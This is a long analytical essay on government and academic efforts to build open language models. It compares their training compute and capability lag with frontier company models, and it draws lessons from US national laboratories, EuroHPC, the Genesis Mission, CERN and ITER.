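A long list of partners probably harms a project more by dividing up the money than by making the work harder. OpenEuroLLM's slow start is popularly blamed on its number of partners, and Hajič agrees that a large consortium makes the work harder. But Olmo 3 came from a single organisation and was about as late as Prelude, while EuroLLM trained three generations with 13 affiliations, and LLM-jp finished a very large model with many participants. These groups all had a small core that could make decisions. BigScience relied on Hugging Face's employees in the same way, and Hajič gives particular credit to OpenEuroLLM's "core partners".

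Control of computers better explains the size of the models. The Swiss and Spanish teams worked with centres that operated their own machines, and Abu Dhabi could pay for the computing its researchers needed. All of them used at least three times as much computation as OpenEuroLLM or EuroLLM, which had to apply for time on shared European machines. Causation may partly run the other way, since sponsors are more willing to give large amounts of computing to teams that have already built something. EuroLLM, for example, got its time on JUPITER after its earlier models worked.

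A stable team seems to matter most for the models that follow the first. EuroLLM and Apertus kept their leaders and could reuse their own tokenizers, data filters and training software. Falcon is a partial counterexample. Several of the engineers behind its first models left in 2023 to found a company, Adaptive ML, but the institute had the money to hire replacements and continued to release new versions. Departures can also create opportunities, and Lambert attributes much of their own rise to senior scientists leaving for closed laboratories.

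There are only about a dozen projects, and money affects all three factors, so nobody can properly separate their effects. Ai2 may soon provide a better test than any comparison between countries. It has few partners and a new cluster with years of funding, but it has lost several of the people who led Olmo 3. If its next large general model is late or weak, a shortage of computers is unlikely to be the reason.

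## How far public models trail the frontier

No public project has come close to the frontier. They are furthest behind in how much computation goes into a model. The gap in capability is smaller, but it is harder to measure because the main rankings mostly cover companies' models.

### Training compute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the training compute of notable AI models. The table compares each public model with the largest training run on Epoch's list when the model was released. The last column shows how long before that release a developer first used as much compute.

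| Public model | Release | Training compute | Largest known run at the time | Times larger | Lag in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (Google's Minerva) | 7 | 10 months |
| Falcon-180B | Sept 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 6 | 6 months |
| Apertus 70B | Sept 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 4) | 79 | 30 months |
| Olmo 3 | Nov 2025 | About 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 500 | 50 months |
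| K2-V2 | Dec 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 100 | 33 months |
| Prelude 9B | Dec 2026 | 5.5 × 10²³ | At least 5 × 10²⁶ | At least 900 | 63 months |

In 2022 and 2023, the largest public training runs were less than a year behind the frontier. Companies have increased their compute enormously since then, while the largest public runs still use little more than Falcon-180B did. Prelude is a deliberately small first model, so its lag reflects the consortium's plans as much as the limits of Europe's computers.

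The companies' compute figures are uncertain. Where a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method it found to be off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of its lists put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which differ by more than a factor of three. If the estimate for Grok 4 were too high by that much, Apertus would still be behind by a factor of about 24.

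### A frontier run on Alps

When Apertus was training at full speed, each processor in Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, performed about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If all 10,752 processors worked at that speed on a run of Grok 4's size, they would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10,752 × 3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.55 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4.9 years

The data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At the same speed per chip, it would finish in four weeks.

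Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers have disclosed little about the compute used to train the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest language-model runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run of December 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 48 years on Alps. That is probably too high, because companies have shifted some effort to post-training and experiments. Epoch thinks that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but more for its development as a whole. A run of 10²⁷ operations, a more cautious guess, would take ten years on Alps. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 GPUs.

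Epoch AI calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. In nine months, the entire Alps supercomputer could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute. That is twelve times the compute used for Apertus and slightly less than a sixth of that used for Grok 4.

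The factor of 79 between Apertus and Grok 4 has two parts. Grok 4 used about 6.5 times as much computing as Alps could have supplied in nine months, and Apertus used only a twelfth of that supply. Switzerland could have made up much of the second factor without buying more chips, although faults and restarts would have wasted perhaps a third of the time. But climate researchers and all the other users would have lost their supercomputer for most of a year.

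### What a frontier run costs

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the cost of large training runs is rising 2.4-fold a year. These estimates include only energy and the hardware's depreciation during the run, not its full purchase price. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch's data up to July 2026, that the most expensive run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's.

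A public project might pay more. At €2.80 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by BLOOM's grant, a run of Grok 4's size on processors like those in Alps would cost about €1.3 billion. That is close to the $1.1 billion Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading run in 2026.

Even a billion dollars is a small part of what a leading company spends on computing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers, a cost that a research project could avoid. But OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research computing alone in 2025, about 300 times Ai2's yearly grant for open models.

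### Who owns the computers

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the computing power in known AI supercomputers rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20 percent. The performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for the leading company machines. At those rates the ratio between them doubles every two years. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and the true public share was probably lower because companies have more reason than universities to keep their machines secret.

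AI compute is also becoming more concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies, xAI, cloud start-ups, governments and universities share the rest.

A developer does not have to own its computers. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly 160 times that of the Alps supercomputer, and OpenAI rents most of it. Abu Dhabi also rented computing capacity from Amazon to train Falcon-180B. Renting would let a public project start sooner, but the project would depend on companies that build or finance competing models.

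### Capability

The best measurements of lag behind the frontier cover open-weight models, the strongest of which come from Chinese companies. These measurements show how closely a well-funded follower can keep up, so they give a minimum for how far public projects trail.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 161. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months and 7 points.

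The gap is similar on another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared each open model on the index with the first closed model to score as high. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

Some other tests show longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public questions partly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or train on them by accident. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

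Public projects are further behind than this. Xu and colleagues acknowledged in the Apertus 1.5 report that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, and Lambert said much the same of Olmo. There are exceptions on particular skills. The small Apertus 1.5 model followed instructions better than every model the Swiss researchers compared it with, including open-weight ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus 1.0 matched or beat some open-weight models of similar size on multilingual benchmarks.

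One rough way to put a number on the lag is to ask when the leading companies first offered what a public model has just gained. Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026 with three major additions:

| Addition in Apertus 1.5 | Early company example | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Optional step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | 22 |
| Understanding images | GPT-4 with image input, September 2023 | 34 |
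| Reading more than 200,000 tokens at once | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 29 |

Olmo 3 did better on the first of these, since Ai2 released a reasoning version 14 months after o1-preview. The date a model gets a feature is only a loose guide to its capability. A later version of the feature can be better than the first, or the team may have had other priorities, as the Swiss did with languages.

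The evidence suggests that the best fully open public models are about two years behind the frontier, though one to three years is plausible. The lag is probably shorter for tasks in less common languages and longer for AI agents that work on their own for hours. Epoch AI measures the frontier's recent pace at 14 points a year, so a two-year lag would be 28 points, a little less than the difference between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.

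### Where the gap comes from

Compute for the final run cannot fully explain the gap, because a team with Apertus's compute could have come much closer to the frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than Apertus's. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 points, close to GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. It also scored about a point more than Grok 4, which took about 86 times as much compute to train, although the margins of error overlap.

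Training on many languages explains little of the difference. About 40 percent of the training text for Apertus 1.0 was in languages other than English. Even if that text contributed nothing to performance in English, the model would have lost the benefit of 40 percent of its compute, a factor of 1.7, while the gap to Grok 4 is a factor of 79. Only 30 percent of BLOOM's training text was in English, so its loss could have been larger.

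The restrictions on data probably matter more, but their effect varies by subject. The Swiss researchers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including older copies of those sites. They also removed personal information and material under restrictive licences. In a companion project, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the opted-out websites. Leaving them out hardly affected general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. A larger model might lose more, because it can learn more of the rare material.

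Apertus was also trained with the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when calculating corrections so that the model does not memorise whole passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of text the model had seen 128 times, without hurting its performance on other tasks.

Post-training is a bigger part of the gap. Turning on the reasoning mode raises the small Apertus 1.5 model's mathematics results by up to 20 points without changing its parameters. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which lacks extended reasoning and scored 137.5 on Epoch's index, and o3, which has it and scored 147. The two models may differ in other ways, but the difference of nearly 10 points equals about eight months of progress at the recent rate. In the Interconnects post on leaving Ai2, Lambert mentions training methods for agents among the areas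 where companies are now improving quickly.

The effects of post-training and money are difficult to separate because good post-training takes many experiments, expensive computing and experienced staff. The $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing paid for work of this kind. Moonshot's example shows that a developer does not need OpenAI's budget, but Moonshot could concentrate on performance, whereas the Swiss team also had to document its data and publish everything. Money and post-training together probably account for most of the two-year lag. Data restrictions probably account for much less, and language coverage for less still.

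### Following at a distance

Supporters of public AI can reply that a public model need not match the frontier's spending, because a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is a strong argument for running older models cheaply, but a weaker one about training, since much of the fall seems to come from cheaper operation.

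A simple calculation shows what cheaper training would do. Suppose that the frontier's compute grows by a factor g each year, and that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor a. If the frontier now uses R times as much compute as a public project with equally good methods, the public model is as capable as the frontier was L years ago, where

(g × a)ᴸ = R, so L = ln R ÷ ln(g × a)

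If the public project's compute stays the same, R grows by the factor g every year, and the lag grows by ln g ÷ ln(g × a) years. With g at 5 and R at 79, the results are:

| Yearly gain from better methods (a) | Lag now | Growth of the lag per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 33 months | 12 months |
| Threefold (3) | 19 months | 7 months |
| Thirteenfold (13) | 13 months | 5 months |

Better methods slow the growth of the lag but cannot stop it while the public budget is flat, because the companies benefit from them too. The calculation favors public projects by assuming that they learn of new methods as soon as the companies do, but it leaves out help such as training on the answers of stronger models. The fivefold growth may be too high for 2026, and slower growth at the frontier would make the lag increase more slowly.

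The record partly supports the reply. In 2022, BLOOM scored a little below GPT-3, which was two years older. If public models trail by about two years today, their lag in performance is roughly unchanged. Their lag in compute tripled over the same period, from 10 months to 30, but published methods and better open-weight models probably offset this. The comparison rests on only two models and a rough estimate, however, and Lambert thinks fully open post-training is falling further behind.

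The evidence on whether open-weight models are catching up is also mixed. *How far behind are open models?* found that their lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were catching up in cyber capabilities and four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The increase from three to four months on Epoch's index is too small to count as a trend.

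Chinese companies have stayed this close even though their training runs have grown more slowly than American ones. DeepSeek's training compute still grew by a little more than a factor of two each year, from 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro in April 2026. The large Apertus model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens between its two releases, which added only about 13 percent to its total compute.

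## Public supercomputers and CERN

Governments have a much better record with supercomputers and particle accelerators than with language models. US national laboratories run three computers that each ranked among the world's fastest when they opened, and CERN runs the most powerful accelerator ever built, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Public bodies can clearly spend billions on difficult technology and build something that works. Whether they could do the same with frontier AI depends on how these projects were organised and what they aimed to do.

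### Who runs a national laboratory

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, but civil servants run only one. At the others, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment and hires an outside organisation to manage the lab. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the nonprofit Battelle, manages Oak Ridge. A company set up by the University of Chicago manages Argonne, and a consortium that includes the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel manages Lawrence Livermore. The department sets each lab's mission, reimburses the operator's costs and pays a fee that depends partly on an annual review. If the department gives the contract to a new operator, most of the scientists stay.

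This model dates from the Manhattan Project. It eases one difficulty in the public AI proposals, because laboratory scientists work for the contractor and are not bound by civil-service pay scales. The department still supervises their pay, and nobody receives shares. In Hart and colleagues' terms, the government keeps residual control of the site and delegates daily management.

The laboratories do not make their own chips. Instead, they use co-design: they tell manufacturers years in advance what their programs will need, test early hardware and adapt their software to it. In 2017 the department gave six companies, including AMD, Intel and Nvidia, $258 million for research on future supercomputers, and required them to cover at least 40 percent of the total cost. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, is using the same approach for two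 machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. According to NNSA (2026), HPE, which also built the Swiss supercomputer Alps, will build them around Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Co-design gives the laboratories machines that suit their work, but the companies keep the knowledge of how to make the chips.

### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second on 64-bit numbers. In 2016, the department began a programme to build such machines. One part, the Exascale Computing Project, was a seven-year, $1.8 billion effort to write the software, according to the project. Separate contracts paid for the machines. The table includes JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, for comparison.

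| Machine | Site | Main suppliers | Approximate contract | First planned for | Reached exascale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | $600m | 2021 | 2022 |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel, HPE | $500m | 2018, as a smaller machine | 2024 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | HPE, AMD | $600m | 2023 | 2024 |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | Eviden, ParTec, Nvidia | €273m | 2024 | 2025 |

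Frontier was close to schedule. Aurora was six years later than first planned, though the machine Argonne got was far more powerful than the one it had ordered. Intel cancelled the processor for the first design in 2017, and the department changed the order to an exascale machine for 2021. Then Intel had trouble making the new chips. Officials still expected Aurora in 2022, according to GAO's *High-Performance Computing*, a 2021 audit by the investigative arm of Congress. Aurora passed the exascale mark in 2024.

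The laboratories could do little about a factory problem at Intel. But the department had deliberately bought different designs for Oak Ridge and Argonne, so the United States still had an exascale machine in 2022. A public AI project that ordered all its chips from one company would not have this protection.

The software project finished in 2024, as planned. Most of its work went into scientific applications and into libraries that let them run on processors from several makers. GAO counted 34 projects for the shared software alone. The department told the auditors that it was unsure how to fund long-term software maintenance, and it had identified the parts of the project that would have to move into other programmes. Its officials also said that other agencies lacked the funds to use the project's results.

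The exascale programme was part of a wider computing initiative with ten agencies and 71 planned efforts. The Energy Department committed $2.2 billion to exascale computing between 2016 and 2020, according to GAO, while most of the other agencies had to fund their work from existing budgets. An executive order required annual progress reports, but the White House science office knew of none. The exascale programme, which did deliver, had its own funding, one department in charge and a target that anyone could check.

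These were also small sums by AI companies' standards. The three American machines cost about $1.7 billion in total, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 16 days in the third quarter of 2026.

### JUPITER and EuroHPC

JUPITER opened in September 2025 and reached exascale that November. It has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the memo by Abecassis and colleagues. The processors are the same type as those in Alps. If each ran as fast as those in the Apertus run, all of JUPITER could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in nine months, a third of the number used to train Grok 4. The Council of the EU (2025) similarly wrote that the EU's best "AI factories", with up to 25,000 processors, "are only capable of developing middle-range AI models".

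EuroHPC, the EU body that buys Europe's shared supercomputers, was short of staff, not money. The European Court of Auditors found its 2024 accounts accurate and its payments legal, and reported €905 million in cash at year-end. EuroHPC needed 54 staff to manage about €7 billion, or €130 million per person, but 14 of the 39 posts it should have filled by the end of 2023 were still vacant a year later.

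The auditors also described how EuroHPC responded to the AI boom. In 2024 the EU gave it the job of setting up the AI factories. EuroHPC asked for proposals in September and by December had chosen seven hosts, which it awarded about €765 million. That is fast for an EU body, but EuroHPC had to cancel or postpone other investments to pay for the factories.

By the end of 2024, EuroHPC's private members had contributed only €2.8 million of the €900 million expected of them by 2027. The auditors blamed rules that exclude these members from buying supercomputers or setting up AI factories, which make up most of EuroHPC's work. The rules keep the machines in public hands but make it impossible to collect the promised private money.

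EuroHPC also shares its suppliers' financial risks. It had paid advances to a company whose finances had come into doubt, and estimated that it could lose up to €88.4 million. A frontier project would have much more money at stake with its suppliers.

### Language models on Frontier

The best-documented attempt to use an exascale machine for large language models took place at Oak Ridge. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues looked for the fastest way to split a model across Frontier, which has 75,264 processors, two on each AMD card. A later study, *Democratizing AI* (2025), used far more of the machine at once.

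| Study | Parameters | Processors, at most | Share of theoretical peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | 22 billion | – | 38% |
| Dash and colleagues | 175 billion | 1,024 | 36% |
| Dash and colleagues | 1 trillion | 3,072 | 32% |
| *Democratizing AI* | 320 billion | 32,768 | 22% |

All of these were tests of speed. Dash and colleagues ran the trillion-parameter model for ten steps. With their recommended settings, that is about 33 million tokens, and they estimate that a full training run would need 20 trillion.

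DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, which BigScience also used, were written for Nvidia processors, so the Oak Ridge team first had to adapt them to AMD hardware. It translated the Nvidia-specific code, compiled in advance the parts that would not compile during a run, and worked with AMD's developers on missing libraries. The team then ran an automated search for the best combination of settings for the 175-billion-parameter model. Many early trials ran out of memory.

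A trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory for training, and each processor has 64 gigabytes. The team spread one copy over 512 processors, cutting each layer into 8 slices and the stack of layers into 64 stages. Each processor sustained 61 trillion operations a second. That is about the same share of peak speed as Apertus reached, but only a fifth of the actual speed, because the Swiss processors are newer and the Oak Ridge team counted each card as two. If all of Frontier could work at this rate, the full run would take

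1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (75,264 × 6.12 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10 months

This is too optimistic. Frontier has room for 147 copies of the model. If each copy processed as much text per step as in the team's recipe, the model would read about 480 million tokens between corrections. Dash and colleagues know of no open model trained with more than 16 million tokens per correction. With very large batches, a model gets too few corrections, and its loss may stop falling or shoot up.

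Smaller batches avoid this but give each processor less computation to do between exchanges of data. The 320-billion-parameter test kept its batches to 16.8 million tokens, which probably explains part of its lower efficiency. At 22 percent of peak, the trillion-parameter run would take more than 14 months on the whole machine, even without faults. It would use only a quarter of Grok 4's compute.

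Ten steps are also too few to reveal the kind of failure that ruined BigScience's 104-billion-parameter trial. Dash and colleagues' recipe for the largest models uses FP16, the number format that BigScience suspected of causing that failure. Frontier can use the safer BF16, and another Oak Ridge team used it for MatGPT, a family of small models for materials science described in *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024).

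MatGPT shows that complete training runs are possible on Frontier at a small scale, but nobody has published a full run there close to the scale of the speed tests. LUMI in Finland has the same AMD processors, and Tilde trained its 30-billion-parameter European model there.

Aurora was the fastest machine in the world on a test of mixed-precision arithmetic in 2024, according to the Exascale Computing Project (2024). But that test involves solving a huge system of equations, which is much easier to organise than training a language model. Argonne and Intel announced in 2023 that Aurora would train AuroraGPT, a scientific model with up to a trillion parameters. The models the team has since described in talks are far smaller, including one with 7 billion parameters.

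### Where simulation machines fall short

Weather and physics simulations have a lot in common with pretraining. A climate model divides the atmosphere into blocks, assigns some to each processor, and has neighbouring processors exchange results at every time step. Supercomputing centres therefore have long experience of keeping thousands of processors synchronised, cooling them and replacing the ones that break.

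However, chips differ in the numerical precision they are designed for. Simulations need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up, while language models train well with 16 bits or fewer. By the manufacturers' figures, the AMD card in Frontier is 4 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 64-bit, and Nvidia's H100 is about 15 times as fast. A public body that buys a machine for both purposes pays for 64-bit capacity that an AI project hardly uses.

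Frontier's network is also slow for its number of processors. Two processors on one card can exchange 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, but a link between servers carries only 25. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) proposes dividing the training state at three levels (within a card, within a server and between servers) to keep as much traffic as possible on the fast links. Such workarounds take expert time that a company with a purpose-built cluster could spend on the model. The Apertus team found that storage can be a problem too.

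Access is probably the biggest obstacle. Frontier's operators share it among many scientific teams through yearly competitions, and normally limit a job to a day or less. The largest competition, INCITE, awards up to 60 percent of the machine's time each year, which is less than even the optimistic ten-month run would need. Shared machines are also harder to secure, as break-ins at several European centres in 2020 showed.

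Most of these problems come from how public bodies choose and share their machines. A government could buy a cluster designed for AI and reserve it for one team.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States has begun to buy machines of this kind. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect the laboratories' computers, data and experimental facilities in one AI platform for science. The programme, called the Genesis Mission, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the department had 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate a first version on at least one scientific problem.

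The largest planned machine is Solstice, which the department announced with Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025. It would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors at Argonne, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If one team had the whole machine and matched the efficiency of the Apertus run, it could reach Grok 4's training compute in about 11 weeks. That would close most of the hardware gap for a single run.

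But the government will share some of the new capacity with companies. For two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, the department agreed with AMD that companies would supply the hardware and capital, the laboratory would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. This gets machines built sooner than an ordinary purchase would, but the public gives up some control over how they are used.

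The mission relies on companies for models as well. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the partners. A start-up is making the department's own model, Genesis-Science-1. The department has the best computers of any public institution and some of the best computational scientists in the world, but it has so far chosen not to build a rival to the leading companies' models.

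The Genesis Mission has awarded grants quickly. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reported nearly 300 selected projects, after a call that drew responses from all 50 states. In October, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297. These figures measure how much research the mission has started, and it is too early to tell whether science has become more productive.

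It is hard to say how much of the money is new. The headline figure is $5 billion (Burt (2026), *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, written shortly before the July selections, counted $320 million in awards and another $294 million on offer, mostly from the department's regular budget. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that some of the first awards went to programmes that had opened in 2024. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has denied reports that the department is diverting research funds to it (interview in Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

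Early in 2026 Gil told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the department would show a "minimum viable product" and progress on its supercomputers within the year. He meets the 17 laboratory directors every week, and told the site that the one way he could see the mission failing was "that we don't move fast enough". That urgency should help with delays like Aurora's, but in a laboratory that ran dangerous models it could put the same pressure on safety testing that critics fear from companies.

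### How CERN works

European proposals more often take CERN as their model. Twelve countries founded it by treaty in 1954 to rebuild European physics and stop scientists from leaving for the United States. It now has 25 member states, which together pay more than CHF 1 billion a year, in proportion to their national income. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, usually a scientist and a government official.

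Hoos and Irgens, who want a treaty-based centre for AI, attribute CERN's success to this structure and to concentrating people and equipment in one place. They also value its independence from industry and any single government, and the way visiting scientists take home what they learn. They accuse the European Commission of using CERN's name for AI factories and research grants that have almost none of these features.

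The treaty seems to have protected long projects. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger accelerator than the LHC, after spending about $2 billion on it and seeing its estimated cost more than double. CERN disclosed in 2001 that the LHC would cost nearly a fifth more than planned. Its members kept the project but did not simply pay the difference. With its annual budget fixed, CERN cut other research, borrowed from the European Investment Bank and opened the machine later. The delay was workable for a collider, but a frontier AI project that waited two years to save money would have to start again.

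### A grid for collisions

The LHC's detectors produce far more data than CERN can process alone. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid divides the work among about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries. CERN records the data and does a first round of processing, about a dozen large centres keep copies and reprocess them, and universities run most of the simulations and analysis. CERN provides about a fifth of the computing power. Shared software lets a physicist submit a job without knowing which country it will run in.

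CERN's computing grid can divide its work among countries because particle collisions can be analysed independently. A computer in Taipei can analyse one while a computer in Bologna analyses another, and neither has to wait for the other. This approach would not work as well for countries that want to pool their computers to pretrain AI, because all the processors must combine their corrections to the model after every step. A slow connection between cities would leave most of them idle.

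*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* suggests getting around this with federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and the sites periodically combine their results. A French national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on such methods. These methods need much less communication, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so developers have to show that the result is as good as normal training. A grid would be better suited to filtering text, writing synthetic training data and running safety tests, because these tasks divide into independent jobs.

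CERN's shared software is a more encouraging precedent. Physicists around the world analyse data with ROOT, which CERN staff began writing in the mid-1990s. They also use Geant4 to simulate how particles pass through matter, as do hospitals and space agencies. CERN has permanent staff who have maintained such programs for decades, whereas the Energy Department was unsure how it would pay for long-term maintenance of its software. CERN's best-known software is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there in 1989 and CERN gave away in 1993.

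### The 2008 accident

CERN sent the first beam around the LHC on 10 September 2008, before engineers had finished testing one of its eight sectors at high current. Nine days later, during those tests, a faulty joint between two superconducting magnets overheated. An electric arc burned through the container of liquid helium that kept the magnets cold. The helium expanded so violently that it pushed magnets weighing many tonnes off their supports. Nobody was in the tunnel and nobody was hurt, but CERN had to remove 53 magnets for repair or replacement.

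The safety design had considered only a much smaller helium leak. The relief valves could handle about 2 kilograms a second, but the actual leak reached about 20. The monitoring system also could not detect a slightly faulty joint before it became dangerous.

CERN published a preliminary account within a month and a fuller one in December. It added hundreds of relief valves and a monitoring system for the joints, then found that other joints had a related weakness. It restarted the LHC in November 2009 and ran it at half the planned energy for the next two years. After a three-year run, CERN shut it down in 2013, largely to reinforce more than 10,000 joints.

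This is good evidence for the prediction that a public operator can wait, especially since CERN was competing with the Tevatron accelerator near Chicago to find the Higgs boson. But CERN owned the damaged magnets, so it had a strong incentive to avoid another accident. A laboratory whose AI model harmed strangers would have a weaker one, though its staff might be just as conscientious. The accident also shows that publicly employed experts can misjudge the worst case by a factor of ten.

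### ITER, with a treaty and without a machine

ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France, also has a treaty, many member governments and a single site. The treaty took effect in 2007. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed moving the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035, and the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. The European Court of Auditors reports that the EU's estimated cost rose from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion in 2024 prices, mostly because of the new plan. The ITER Council agreed to work to the plan but did not formally approve it.

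ITER differs from CERN largely in how its members contribute. CERN's members mostly contribute money to its regular budget, and CERN decides what to buy. ITER's members contribute many of the components themselves, through separate national or regional agencies, so that their industries learn to make them. Parts from different continents have to fit together, and a late or faulty part from one member delays the rest. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* recommends in-kind contributions for a multinational AI project. Contributing existing computing time would be fairly harmless, but dividing the model's development among national teams would risk the same problems.

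ITER is also a harder engineering problem than the LHC was, so its structure is not solely to blame. Still, it shows that a treaty protects slow projects as well as good ones. The theory of soft budgets predicts this, because members that have already spent so much, and are bound by the treaty until 2042, will find it easier to pay more than to leave.

### How far the CERN analogy goes

CERN's council approved the LHC in December 1994. The first beam came almost 14 years later, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. An AI project approved today on that timetable would train its first model in 2040. The exascale programme was faster, but Frontier still took six years from the programme's start in 2016. Much of the delay in both cases came from relying on technology that did not yet exist. A public AI project could avoid this by buying chips already on sale, but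 it would then have to compete with AI companies for them.

CERN's model conflicts more fundamentally with the need for secrecy. Under its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results. Thousands of visiting scientists pass through its site. A project that had to keep a dangerous model's weights on its own servers could not operate this openly, and members might not trust each other with the weights. The American laboratories are a better precedent for secret work. Exascale Computing Project lists El Capitan's purpose as classified computing for the nuclear stockpile, while Frontier, under the same department, serves open science. One government can run both open and secret laboratories much more easily than 25 governments can jointly run a secret one.

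CERN has never had a commercial rival, and specialists in superconducting magnets have few other employers to choose from. ITER had the same advantage when it began, but private companies and national programmes are now developing their own fusion reactors. The Court of Auditors warns that projects in other countries could make ITER less relevant before it is finished. A public AI project would face such competition from the start.

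The LHC and Frontier also had fixed targets. Physicists knew roughly what energy they needed to find the Higgs boson or rule it out, and a decade of delay did not change that figure. Exascale meant 10¹⁸ operations a second in both 2016 and 2022. A public AI project could also choose a fixed target, such as matching a particular model on particular tests. Judging by the national laboratories' record, it would have a fair chance of success, but companies would have built better models by the time it reached the target.

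## Government IT projects

Governments commission far more software than accelerators or supercomputers, and they have a terrible reputation for it. Nighohossian's evidence against public AI came from two government IT systems, Healthcare.gov and the tax authority's old software. Large samples are a better guide than famous failures to how often such projects fail, because systems that work don't prompt inquiries.

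### What IT projects cost

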